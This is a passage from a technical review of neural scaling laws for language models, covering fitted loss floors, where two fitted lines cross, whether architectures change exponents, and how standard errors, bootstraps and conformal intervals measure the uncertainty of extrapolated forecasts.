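The exponent rises by 54% from the top of the table to the bottom, although the runs are the same. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that the data do not determine the exponent uniquely, which seems right. But the fitted floor is well below the limit in every row, and a limit that the fit never reaches shouldn't affect the result. Part of the spread may therefore come from where the fitting program stopped. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* handles the same trade-off more cautiously by reporting sets of compatible floors and exponents instead of a single best pair.

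Ferbach and colleagues' remedy is a formula that adds two power laws. It gives an exponent of about 0.21 for a part of the loss that falls quickly, about 0.03 for a part that falls slowly, and a floor of 0.106 nats. They suggest that the familiar 0.05 may be an average over two phases of scaling. The new formula fits the points more closely, as expected with two extra constants, and it may describe the range they tested well. But its floor is hard to believe. A loss of 0.106 nats would mean that a perfect model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 90%, and ordinary web text is surely less predictable than that.

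Two analyses can disagree even when both include a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the Chinchilla formula to the recovered runs and got a compute exponent of 0.178, the same as Besiroglu and colleagues. When it replaced the formula with a small neural network that learned the loss from N and D, the compute exponent was 0.16. Fitting each model size separately gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the formula uses a single data exponent, β, for all model sizes.

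### What the floor stands for

Hoffmann and colleagues say that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal model, but a fitted floor needn't equal that entropy. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also trained two-layer transformers with a context of at most 100 tokens, and its fit gave a floor of 2.80 nats and a compute exponent of 0.212. Ferbach and colleagues used the same tokenizer and similar web text, and their fit gives a total loss of about 2.5 nats for their model with 2.62 billion parameters. The floor for the small networks is therefore higher than the loss a better network reaches, because it includes loss that two layers and a short context can't remove, however wide the network becomes. These networks also have the steepest compute exponent of any fit discussed here, but that isn't a reason to choose them.

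Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) offer another account of why the total loss flattens in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*. They split the loss into three parts and measured each in 32 models. One part, which depends on how high the model ranks the correct token, fell as a power law as the models grew. The other two showed no consistent trend with size. As the first part shrinks, the others make up more of the total, so the curve bends much as it would if the loss had a floor. The evidence is modest. On Wikipedia text, the power law explained 86% of the variation in the ranking part across all 32 models, compared with 84% for the whole loss. On a collection of web text, it fit the whole loss better than the ranking part in two of the three model families.

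### Before comparing two exponents

A reader should first check whether each formula has a floor, what the floor's value is, and whether the researchers fitted it or set it in advance. The reader should then check whether both exponents are for compute-optimal models. The method of counting compute also affects the exponent. In Ferbach and colleagues' fits with a floor, changing only that method moved the exponent from 0.065 to 0.074.

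Two exponents may not be comparable even if both papers subtract a floor from the loss, because the floors may be different. Ferbach and colleagues' exponent of 0.074 and the original Chinchilla fit's 0.155 both describe reducible loss, yet the second is about twice the first. Ferbach and colleagues' floor is 1.05 nats, and the Chinchilla fit's is 1.69.

Comparing local slopes at the same compute is fairer. At 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, within the range of both studies, Ferbach and colleagues' fit gives a total loss of 2.68 nats, of which 61% is reducible. Its local slope is 0.074 × 0.61, or 0.045. The original Chinchilla fit has a local slope of 0.050 at that point. The local slopes differ by about 10%, although the exponents seemed to differ by a factor of two.

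## How well can the point where two fitted lines cross be known?

Two fitted laws with different exponents cross somewhere, and the crossing can matter a great deal. It may be the scale at which one training method overtakes another, or at which two laws from the same paper start to contradict each other. Write the two laws as

ln L₁ = b₁ − α₁ ln C and ln L₂ = b₂ − α₂ ln C

where b is the intercept, the value of ln L at one unit of compute. Setting them equal gives the compute at the crossing, C*:

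ln C* = (b₂ − b₁) / (α₂ − α₁)

Exponents for the loss are small and differ by even less, so dividing by their difference magnifies any error in the intercepts. Raising one line by 1% moves the crossing by a factor of 1.6 in compute if the slopes differ by 0.02, and by a factor of 12 if they differ by 0.004.

### The breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues predicted

Kaplan and colleagues found such a crossing between two of their own laws. Their compute law assumes plenty of data, but their recipe for efficient training puts most extra compute into larger models, so the training text grows only as C^0.27. Their data law gives the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. Combining that law with this growth rate gives a line with a slope of 0.095 × 0.27, or about 0.026. The compute law falls almost twice as fast, so it must eventually predict a lower loss than the text allows.

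They put the crossing at about 10^4 petaFLOP-days, 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats, and warned that the numbers could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. We can reproduce the estimate from their constants. With compute in petaFLOP-days and data growing as 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 tokens, the lines are

- compute law: ln L = 0.978 − 0.0500 ln C
- data law: ln L = 0.751 − 0.0257 ln C

The intercepts differ by 0.227 and the slopes by 0.0243, so ln C* is 9.3 and C* is about 11,000 petaFLOP-days.

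But the paper also gives the growth of data as 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, which moves the crossing to about 110,000. The increase comes from the prefactor, the number in front of C. Doubling it lowers the loss that the data law predicts by 6.4%, which raises the crossing about 15-fold. The new slope alone would lower the crossing to 7,900.

The prefactor depends on batch size. The paper's critical batch size is a compromise between saving time and saving compute. Training at that batch size uses twice the minimum compute and processes twice as many tokens. This doesn't fully explain the change, because the paper's formula for the best model size gives a prefactor of only 2.2 × 10^10 at that batch size.

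The data law also has two versions. The simple fit has an exponent of 0.095, and the joint fit has an exponent of 0.103 and a different constant. Combining each version with each growth rule gives four crossings.

| Growth of data (tokens) | Crossing with the simple data law | Crossing with the joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | 11,000 petaFLOP-days | 260,000 petaFLOP-days |
| 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | 110,000 petaFLOP-days | 3,300,000 petaFLOP-days |

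The largest estimate of the crossing point is about 300 times the smallest, so a margin of error of one order of magnitude either way looks too narrow. The loss at the crossing varies much less, from 1.67 nats down to 1.26.

Changing the compute exponent can move the crossing in either direction. Suppose we replace 0.050 with the paper's other estimate, 0.054. If we keep the predicted loss the same at 1 petaFLOP-day, an amount of compute within the range of the experiments, the crossing falls from 11,000 petaFLOP-days to 3,000. If we instead keep the constant k in L = (k/C)^α, the crossing rises to 47,000, because the line then pivots at C = k, which is 3.1 × 10^8 petaFLOP-days, far beyond any of the runs. So we need the constant as well as the exponent to locate a crossing.

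"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conjectures that models at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, so the loss there, 1.7 nats, would roughly estimate the text's entropy. That is close to the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats, but the two studies used different text, and the other three crossings in the table have losses of 1.49 nats or less.

Developers have since gone well past 10^4 petaFLOP-days, which is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) describes 10^25 FLOP, about 12 times as much, as the budget of a modern pretraining run. The prediction assumed that data would grow slowly with compute, and developers had abandoned that approach by then, so these larger runs don't refute it. Chinchilla used about 6,800 petaFLOP-days and 1.4 trillion tokens,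 whereas the 2020 recipe would have used about 220 billion tokens for the same compute.

The contradiction can disappear if data grows faster. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that data would have to grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting. At that rate, the data law would fall with a slope of 0.051, slightly faster than the compute law, and the compute law would never drop below it.

### From a steeper slope to a compute advantage

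The same algebra shows how much compute a better training method saves. Suppose two methods reach the same loss at compute C₀, and the newer one has the larger exponent, α₂ instead of α₁. If the newer method uses compute C, the older one needs some larger amount C′ to match it, where

(C′/C₀)^α₁ = (C/C₀)^α₂

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the newer method's compute advantage:

C′/C = (C/C₀)^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

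The advantage depends on the ratio of the exponents. Raising the exponent from 0.050 to 0.052 makes the power 0.04, so the advantage grows to a factor of 1.7 over a millionfold increase in compute. Raising it to 0.055 makes the power 0.1 and the factor 4. These gains are modest for so much scaling, but they keep growing, unlike the saving from a better constant.

The formula also works for laws with a floor, as long as both methods have the same floor. If the floors differ, the advantage is no longer a power law.

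### Can a change of architecture improve the exponent?

Chen and colleagues claim to have made the line steeper for language models. Their main method, model growth, makes a transformer deeper partway through training. At first, the network has opening blocks of layers, two copies of a core in sequence, and closing blocks. About 70% of the way through training, the researchers duplicate the two cores to make four. They also add a "boundary operator" before each core and before the closing blocks. This operator rescales the signal and adds back the output of the opening blocks.

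The comparison used eight standard models and seven grown ones, trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, with about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP per run. With the same loss floor for both fits, the exponent was 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the grown one. By the formula, the grown models' compute advantage should then increase by a factor of about 1.25 over a hundredfold increase in compute. The measured advantage rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over that range, a factor of 1.19.

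The comparisons within the study help separate changes of slope from constant gains. The boundary operator alone, which adds no parameters, gave an advantage that rose from 1.12 to 1.25. Making a standard transformer deeper from the start gave a constant advantage of 1.08. Giving each copy of the core its own weights, instead of sharing one set, also helped by a roughly constant factor. The study's hypothesis is that a network can't use all its depth early in training, and that larger models waste more compute this way because they are deeper.

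To test the fit, they repeated the ladders on FineWeb-Edu, a related dataset, and trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, using 8 times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They estimated the advantage at 1.8 for that run and projected 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

The held-out run supports the line fitted to the grown models, but it doesn't measure the gap between the two lines. The study has no standard transformer at that scale, so the figure of 1.8 depends on extrapolating the standard line. That figure is also equivalent to a difference of only 6 or 7% in reducible loss. If the reducible loss at that scale is about 1 nat, the two methods differ by about 0.07 nats, and the forecast for the held-out run was off by almost half that amount.

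The projection to 10^25 FLOP is even less certain. The reported standard errors for the slopes are below 0.001, and the FineWeb-Edu exponents, 0.1146 and 0.1095, differ by 0.0051. If each slope has a standard error of 0.001 and the errors are independent, changing that difference by two standard errors either way gives an advantage between 2.0 and 3.7. This range assumes the reported advantage of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP and ignores any error in the shared floor, which was fitted to the standard models alone.

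Tuning may matter more than statistical error. Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately, including the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates to the model's parameters. When they used the standard transformer's settings to train models that had only the boundary operator, the advantage stayed constant instead of rising. Leaving the learning rate unchanged across model sizes hurt the standard transformer more than the new designs, so poor tuning can also make a new design look better than it is. Either mistake could matter when the slopes differ by only 5%.

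The grown model also matched an estimated score for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks, with about a twentieth of the compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison only indicative because the training data differed. According to their fitted curves, the new design accounts for a saving of only 2.5 to 3.5 times on these tasks, so most of the twentyfold saving must come from something else.

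Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models across a wide range of data and architectures. For example, the part of the loss due to limited depth falls in inverse proportion to depth, because the layers act like an ensemble whose errors average out. If so, practical gains come from the coefficients. The two papers may be compatible, since Liu and Gore allow for better classes of model with different exponents, and a network that grows during training might belong to such a class.

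*Coupled Scaling* (2026) gives evidence of changed exponents outside language models too. It describes neural networks for predicting forces between atoms whose exponents improved when their design matched the symmetries of the task. But those networks also differed in width and other respects, so the improvement can only be attributed to the combination of changes. The paper also cites work in which networks that learned their own features scaled better on hard problems but barely better on easy ones.

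### Transformers and the networks they replaced

The clearest difference in slope comes from a much older change of architecture, from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language models used before 2017, to transformers. Using a floor of 1.9 nats for both, Gundlach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, its estimated advantage was a factor of 77.

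By the formula at the start of this section, these fitted lines cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fit, so the crossing has little meaning. Changing the LSTM exponent by 0.001, its stated margin of error, would also move the crossing by a factor of three.

Extrapolating in the other direction has larger consequences. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers trained on the 2020 data recipe. Switching to the Chinchilla recipe multiplies that gain by 3.7, and other improvements bring the total to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated a sevenfold gain from the transformer, or about 20% of the progress over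 nine years.

The models behind the new estimate had at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they kept the intercepts fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range is misleading, because changing a line's slope while fixing its value at 1 FLOP also changes the losses in the range where the researchers had measurements.

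I trust the direction of this result much more than its size. A 25% error would still leave the transformer with a clearly steeper slope. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that LSTMs matched transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning could narrow the gap, since they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs.

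### Slope gains and constant gains

Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested appeared to be constant gains. They changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and several parts of the transformer, and most changes saved less than a factor of two in compute. The savings also overlapped. On small models, the separate gains, including the move from LSTMs, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

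The two kinds of gain aren't sharply distinct. Gundlach and colleagues call the exponents of an early-style transformer and a modern one, 0.089 and 0.093, nearly identical, but Chen and colleagues present a pair with a similar ratio as an improvement in the exponent. The table applies the formula for compute advantage to each pair, assuming that the two methods start out equal.

| Change | Exponents | Advantage after 1,000× compute | Advantage after 1,000,000× compute |
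|---|---|---|---|
| Early-style to modern transformer | 0.089 to 0.093 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Standard to grown transformer | 0.1113 to 0.1168 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 0.067 to 0.093 | 15 | 210 |

A gain can also depend on scale without a simple change of exponent, as with the move to the Chinchilla recipe. According to the formulas Gundlach and colleagues use, the older recipe divides compute almost correctly at around 6 × 10^18 FLOP and gives models too little data above that. The penalty for using the older recipe therefore shrinks at first and then grows. Their formula gives the factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget and a factor of about 46 at 10^25 FLOP.

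When an algorithm's gains grow with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that activate only some of their parameters for each token, trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers, because the advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

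They also point out that a method could do worse in small experiments and still do better at large scale. Suppose a new method has an exponent of 0.052 instead of 0.050, but needs 40% more compute than the old one in the largest test. It would catch up after compute had grown another 4,500-fold (1.4^25). If it actually needed 50% more compute, that would become 25,000-fold, and if it needed 40% more but its exponent were 0.051, it would be 20 million-fold. A laboratory could measure these numbers quite carefully and still not know whether the new method would overtake the old one at any budget it could afford.

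## How uncertain is a fitted slope, and how does the error grow with distance?

Repeating a scaling study with new random seeds would give a slightly different slope. We can use regression theory to estimate how much the slope would vary and how much that would affect a forecast at a larger scale. In the example below, nine runs between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP give a forecast for 10^25 FLOP with a margin of about ±3%. If the nine runs stop at 10^20 FLOP, the margin is more than twice as wide.

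### The standard error of a slope

Write x for ln C and y for ln L. Least squares picks the line y = b − αx that makes the squared vertical distances to the points add up to as little as possible. Those distances are the residuals, and the scatter s is their typical size:

s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2))

Here n is the number of runs, and the 2 accounts for the two constants in the line. Because y is a logarithm, a scatter of 0.01 means the losses typically lie about 1% from the line. This is realistic, since Kaplan and colleagues estimated a random variation of 0.02 nats, which is 0.8% of a loss of 2.5 nats.

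The standard error of the slope is

SE(α) = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of ln C, the centre of the data. A run at the centre adds nothing to the sum, because it helps to fix the height of the line but not its tilt. The runs at the two ends add the most.

A forecast at some other point x* has a standard error of

SE(line at x*) = s × √(1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The 1/n term is the uncertainty in the height of the line. The other term is the uncertainty in the slope, multiplied by the distance from the centre of the data. Far from the data, the slope term is the larger one, and the error grows in proportion to the number of doublings from the centre.

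### Nine runs over four decades

Suppose a laboratory trains nine models at 10^18, 3.2 × 10^18, 10^19 and so on up to 10^22 FLOP, a range of four decades (factors of ten), and the scatter is 1%. In natural logarithms, the squared distances from the centre, 10^20 FLOP, add up to 79.5. The square root of that is 8.9, so the standard error of the slope is 0.01 / 8.9, or 0.0011.

A 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side of the fitted slope, rather than the usual 1.96, because the laboratory has to estimate the scatter from the same nine runs. If the fitted slope is 0.050, the interval runs from 0.047 to 0.053, so the laboratory can't distinguish 0.050 from 0.052 with a ladder of this quality.

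A model at 10^25 FLOP is five orders of magnitude from the centre, or 11.5 in natural log units. The slope contributes an error of 11.5 × 0.0011, or 1.3%, and the height of the line contributes 0.3%. Added in quadrature, these still come to 1.3%, and multiplying by 2.36 gives a 95% band of about ±3.2%. At a slope of 0.05, a 3.2% error is equivalent to a factor of 1.9 in compute.

If the same laboratory spreads its nine runs over only two decades, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, the standard error of the slope doubles to 0.0022. The target of 10^25 FLOP is also further away, at six decades from the new centre. Together, these changes widen the band at the target to about ±7.4%, or a factor of 4.4 in compute.

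### Range and number of runs

Doubling the number of decades a ladder spans halves the standard error of the slope, whereas doubling the number of runs reduces it by only about 30%. A lab working within two decades would need 43 runs to match the precision of the nine runs over four decades, both for the slope and for the band at 10^25.

Those 43 runs would still use only about a fifteenth of the wide ladder's compute, because the single run at 10^22 FLOP accounts for two-thirds of the wide ladder's total. If random scatter were the only source of error, a laboratory could therefore get precision by training many small models. The main drawback, which the formula leaves out, is that a short ladder may look straight when the true curve bends.

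Extending the ladder downwards is another way to gain range with little compute. Nine runs from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP give the same slope error of 0.0011 and a band of ±4.3% at 10^25, using a hundredth of the compute of the original ladder. But very small models are harder to tune. *Small-Scale Experiments* searched at random over hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 configurations for each model size, and the fitted law was accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

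Poor tuning can only raise a loss, so its errors don't cancel out as random ones do. Their effect depends on where they occur, because the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values of ln L, with weights

wᵢ = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

For the four-decade ladder and a target of 10^25 FLOP, the largest run has a weight of 0.78 in the forecast, the middle run 0.11 and the smallest −0.56. If poor tuning leaves the smallest model's loss 3% too high, the line becomes too steep and the forecast comes out 1.7% too low. The same error in the middle run raises the forecast by only 0.3%.

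*Small-Scale Experiments* uses this to plan experiments, giving more tuning to the model sizes whose errors matter most, after accounting for the compute each run takes. It estimates that the tuning error at a given size shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of configurations tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the error takes four times as many configurations when γ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many when γ is 1, which is roughly what the study found for its larger models.

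The study also recommends a few well-separated sizes over many similar ones. This is consistent with the regression formula, which gives a standard error for the slope of 0.0008 instead of 0.0011 when four runs are placed at each end of the four-decade ladder and one in the middle. The drawback is that the middle run is then the only check on whether the line is straight.

### The line and the next run

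The band of ±3.2% is for the line, which is the average result of many runs at 10^25 FLOP. A single new run will also have its own scatter, so the interval that should contain it is wider:

SE(new run at x*) = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The table gives the half-width of both 95% intervals for the two ladders of nine runs.

| Forecast for | Line, runs up to 10^22 | New run, runs up to 10^22 | Line, runs up to 10^20 | New run, runs up to 10^20 |
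|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.3% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 10.1% |

The difference between the band for the line and the interval for a new run matters most near the data. At 10^20 FLOP, the centre of the wide ladder, the band for the line would contain only about half of new runs. At 10^25 it would contain about 90%, because the uncertainty in the slope is larger there than the scatter of a single run. More runs can make the band for the line arbitrarily narrow, but with 1% scatter the interval for a new run never gets much below ±2%.

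### What a bootstrap measures

Many scaling papers estimate uncertainty by computer instead of by formula. In the ordinary bootstrap, the researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing runs, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the law to the new dataset, repeat the procedure many times, and use the spread of the fitted values to estimate the sampling error. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) did this with 1,500 resamples and reported the range containing the middle 95%. Unlike separate error bars, the resamples also showed which fitted constants rise and fall together.

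Resampling runs is awkward for short ladders. With nine runs, the largest is missing from 35% of the resamples, and both ends are missing from 10%, so many of the refits cover a shorter range than the real ladder. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* avoids this with a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps every run at its own scale. The paper flips the sign of each residual at random, adds the residuals back to the fitted curve and refits, repeating this 4,000 times for some of its laws. The wild bootstrap also works when the scatter varies from scale to scale. But residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors, because the line was fitted to those same points, so without a correction the slope's standard error on the nine-run ladder would be about 17% too small.

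*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) calls its procedure bootstrapping, but the intervals are much narrower than a bootstrap would give. It refitted its law to 100 random subsets, each containing 90% of the observations, drawn without replacement. Any two subsets share most of their runs, so the refits are bound to be similar. For an average or a regression coefficient, the standard deviation across such subsets is only about a third of the true standard error. The paper takes its narrow intervals as a sign that the coefficients are stable, but it should have tripled their widths first.

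Even a correct bootstrap measures only the variation that the researcher resampled. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) kept its fitted laws fixed and resampled the held-out configurations on which it tested them. It notes that its intervals leave out uncertainty from training seeds and fitting the laws.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), which extends the Chinchilla formula to repeated data, warns against using the bootstrap spread as the uncertainty of a prediction. The spread measures how much the fit varies, not how far a new run will be from the fit, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows even if the formula is wrong.

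Their own comparison of formulas shows another hazard. They fitted two formulas to each of 200 resamples, counted how often the first predicted better, and tested the count as if it came from 200 independent trials. But the resamples all reuse the same data. A formula that won 60% of the time would get a p-value of about 0.006 with 200 resamples and one close to zero with 2,000, even though nobody had trained another model. The win rate is informative, but its p-value mostly reflects the number of resamples.

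### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the points are independent, their scatter is the same at every scale, the law has the right shape, and the researcher chose the range of runs without looking at the results. Scaling studies often break all four assumptions.

Errors are not independent when several points come from one training run. In three of their four experiments, Bryant and Liu trained each model at a constant learning rate and branched off at several budgets, finishing each branch with a short final phase of training. Getting several measurements from one long run saves a lot of compute, but an unlucky start to that run affects all of them. In the extreme case where the three points from each run share the same error, nine points provide only as much information as three, and the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7. Resampling whole runs instead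 of separate points would account for the shared error.

Scatter also varies between settings. Bryant and Liu looked at an earlier collection of 324 runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, which included repeated runs at 18 settings. The repeats typically differed by 0.027 nats, but at three of the settings they differed by 0.17 to 0.36 nats. How much a noisy run affects the forecast depends on its size. If the largest of the nine runs has twice the scatter of the others, the standard error of the forecast at 10^25 rises by 42%, compared with 1% if the middle run does.

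The shape of the law is a bigger problem. Zhao and Ren draw a widening band like the one described here and note that it assumes the power law holds and the floor is known. If the forecaster leaves out the floor, the band can miss the true loss by a wide margin. For example, the original Chinchilla fit gives losses at the nine scales from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. A straight line fitted to those losses on logarithmic axes, with no random scatter added, predicts 1.42 nats at 10^25 FLOP, where the Chinchilla formula gives 1.84. Treating the misfit as random scatter gives a 95% band of about ±7%, but the forecast is 23% too low.

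With the wide ladder, the misfit would at least be easy to see, because the two end points lie more than 3% above the line and the middle points lie below it, while the scatter is only 1%. With nine runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, the misfit is below 1% everywhere and would probably go unnoticed, yet the forecast is 35% too low. This is the strongest reason to prefer a wide range to a large number of runs, because 43 runs over a short range reduce the error from scatter but don't bring the target closer.

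Including a floor gets the shape right but makes the fitted values much less certain. Suppose the Chinchilla formula is correct, the wide ladder has 1% scatter, and the researcher estimates the floor, the constant and the exponent together. By the usual linear approximation, the exponent of 0.155 then has a standard error of 0.017, about 15 times that of the straight-line fit, and the floor has a standard error of 0.10 nats. The band at 10^25 FLOP is about ±7%, only twice as wide as before, because a fit that overestimates the floor also overestimates the exponent, and the two errors partly cancel.

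The cancellation doesn't last as the forecast moves further from the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged when extended, because each levels off at its own estimate of the floor, and those estimates varied widely.

The choice of runs can leave other constants almost undetermined. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, parameters and tokens grow together, and the fit can hardly separate the effect of model size on loss from the effect of data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the confidence intervals for the two coefficients widen sharply as the exponents for parameters and data approach each other. Runs at a single ratio can still measure how loss falls at that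 ratio, but they are a poor guide to models with a different one.

### Error bars that depend on the window

The last assumption, that the range of runs is fixed, is easy to overlook because each decision to exclude runs seems reasonable. Researchers drop the smallest models because those don't yet follow the law, or the largest because something else has begun to limit them, and either choice can change the fitted slope.

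In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict that the exponent for data is γ/(2β), where γ and β are both measured from the text itself. Here γ (unrelated to the γ used earlier) describes how quickly the next token becomes more predictable given more of the preceding text, and β describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them.

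| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by a language model) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For WikiText, only the first few points of the curve for γ had settled, so they estimated γ from the first three. A line through three points leaves almost nothing to resample, so they calculated the error bar from the first four. They say the ±0.016 should be read as uncertainty from the choice of fitting window, not as a purely statistical standard error.

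The exponents Cagnetta and colleagues measured directly from trained models show the effect even more clearly. On TinyStories, fitting the five smallest datasets gave a 95% interval of 0.177 to 0.195, while fitting the first twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175. The intervals don't overlap, even though the second fit includes all five points from the first. Each interval covers only the random error within its own window, not the difference between windows. The researchers expect their law to break down when a model has enough data to use its whole context, which could explain the drift.

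This also affects how strongly the measurements support the theory. The predicted range for TinyStories, 0.172 to 0.198, overlaps the measured interval for every window, though only barely for the longest. The predicted range spans one standard error either way, while the measured intervals are 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, which is too wide to test the theory strictly.

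### Do 95% intervals contain 95% of larger runs?

The direct way to check an interval is to see how often it contains the result. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi did this in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, using simulated data modelled on Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They fitted scaling laws by ordinary least squares and extrapolated to held-out scales. According to their abstract, the nominal 95% intervals had a joint coverage of only 61%.

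That figure is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't define "joint". If it means that the results at every held-out scale must fall inside their intervals, a figure well below 95% is normal. Ten independent intervals, each with 95% coverage, would all contain their results only about 60% of the time. Errors along one extrapolated line aren't independent, so this is at most part of the explanation.

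According to the abstract, least-squares intervals also systematically cover too little once the extrapolation distance exceeds the scale of the residuals. That can't be true of every such interval, because the textbook interval for a new run has the right coverage at any distance if the true relationship is a straight line and the scatter is normal with constant variance. The shortfall must come from a broken assumption or from using the band for the line as the interval for a new run.

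Their remedy is conformal prediction, which uses measured errors instead of an assumed error distribution. The researcher keeps some runs out of the fit, predicts each of them, and records the size of each error on a logarithmic scale. The margin for a 90% interval is roughly the error that 90% of those runs stayed within. In the same simulations, this method achieved 89.7% coverage against a 90% target, with wider intervals. A finite 90% margin requires at least nine held-out runs, so a ladder of nine runs would have none left for the fit.

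The method's guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the new run and the held-out runs could swap places without changing the probabilities. A run at 10^25 FLOP can't swap places with runs that stop at 10^22. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that conformal intervals have the promised coverage on average over data like the calibration data, but have no such guarantee outside that data's range. The 89.7% result shows that the method worked for the curve and noise the researchers simulated, but it is weak evidence about a real model trained with a thousand times more compute than the rest.

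Bryant and Liu try to reduce the mismatch by testing the law on larger runs than those used to fit it. They sort the runs by compute, fit the law to the lowest 40%, predict the runs above the cut and record the errors. Then they raise the cut by five percentage points and repeat, until it passes 85%. This is much closer to the real task of extrapolation than a random split would be.

The exchangeability problem remains, because the final forecast is for a larger run than any rehearsal predicted. Several of the errors also come from the same large runs, so the list contains less information than the same number of independent errors would. Because the method pools errors from all distances, it gives the same percentage margin to a run just above the ladder as to one a thousand times larger.

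## Why did estimates of the best model size disagree by more than their stated errors?

The best model size, N, grows with compute, C, as N ∝ C^a, where a is the allocation exponent. Compute is about 6 × N × D, where D is the amount of training text, so D grows as C^(1−a). Kaplan and colleagues put a at 0.73 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.50 in 2022.

Suppose two developers agree on the best model size for today's budget, and each then gets 1,000 times as much compute. The first uses an exponent of 0.73 for model size, and so trains a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text. The second uses 0.50, and makes both the model and the text 32 times as large. The first developer's model is therefore 4.9 times as large as the second's (1,000^0.23).

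Choosing the wrong exponent would waste compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, a model 4.9 times the best size has a reducible loss 17% higher than necessary, and a model of the best size could reach the same loss with 42% of the compute. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the 2020 law gives a best size of about 820 billion parameters, nearly 12 times Chinchilla's size.

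### A shallow minimum

To measure a, researchers usually choose several compute budgets, train models of different sizes at each one, and note which size has the lowest loss. The slope of ln N against ln C for those best sizes is a.

The best model size is hard to locate because the loss barely changes near it. Under the same refit, doubling the model from its best size at a fixed budget raises the reducible loss by only 3.1%. At 6 × 10^20 FLOP that is about 0.016 nats, less than the random variation of 0.02 nats between runs.

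A flaw in training that hurts small models more than large ones also raises the apparent best size. If it adds 0.01 nats to the loss for every halving of model size, the apparent best size at this budget rises by about 24%. If the flaw is worse at some budgets than at others, it also changes the slope.

### From 0.84 to 0.50

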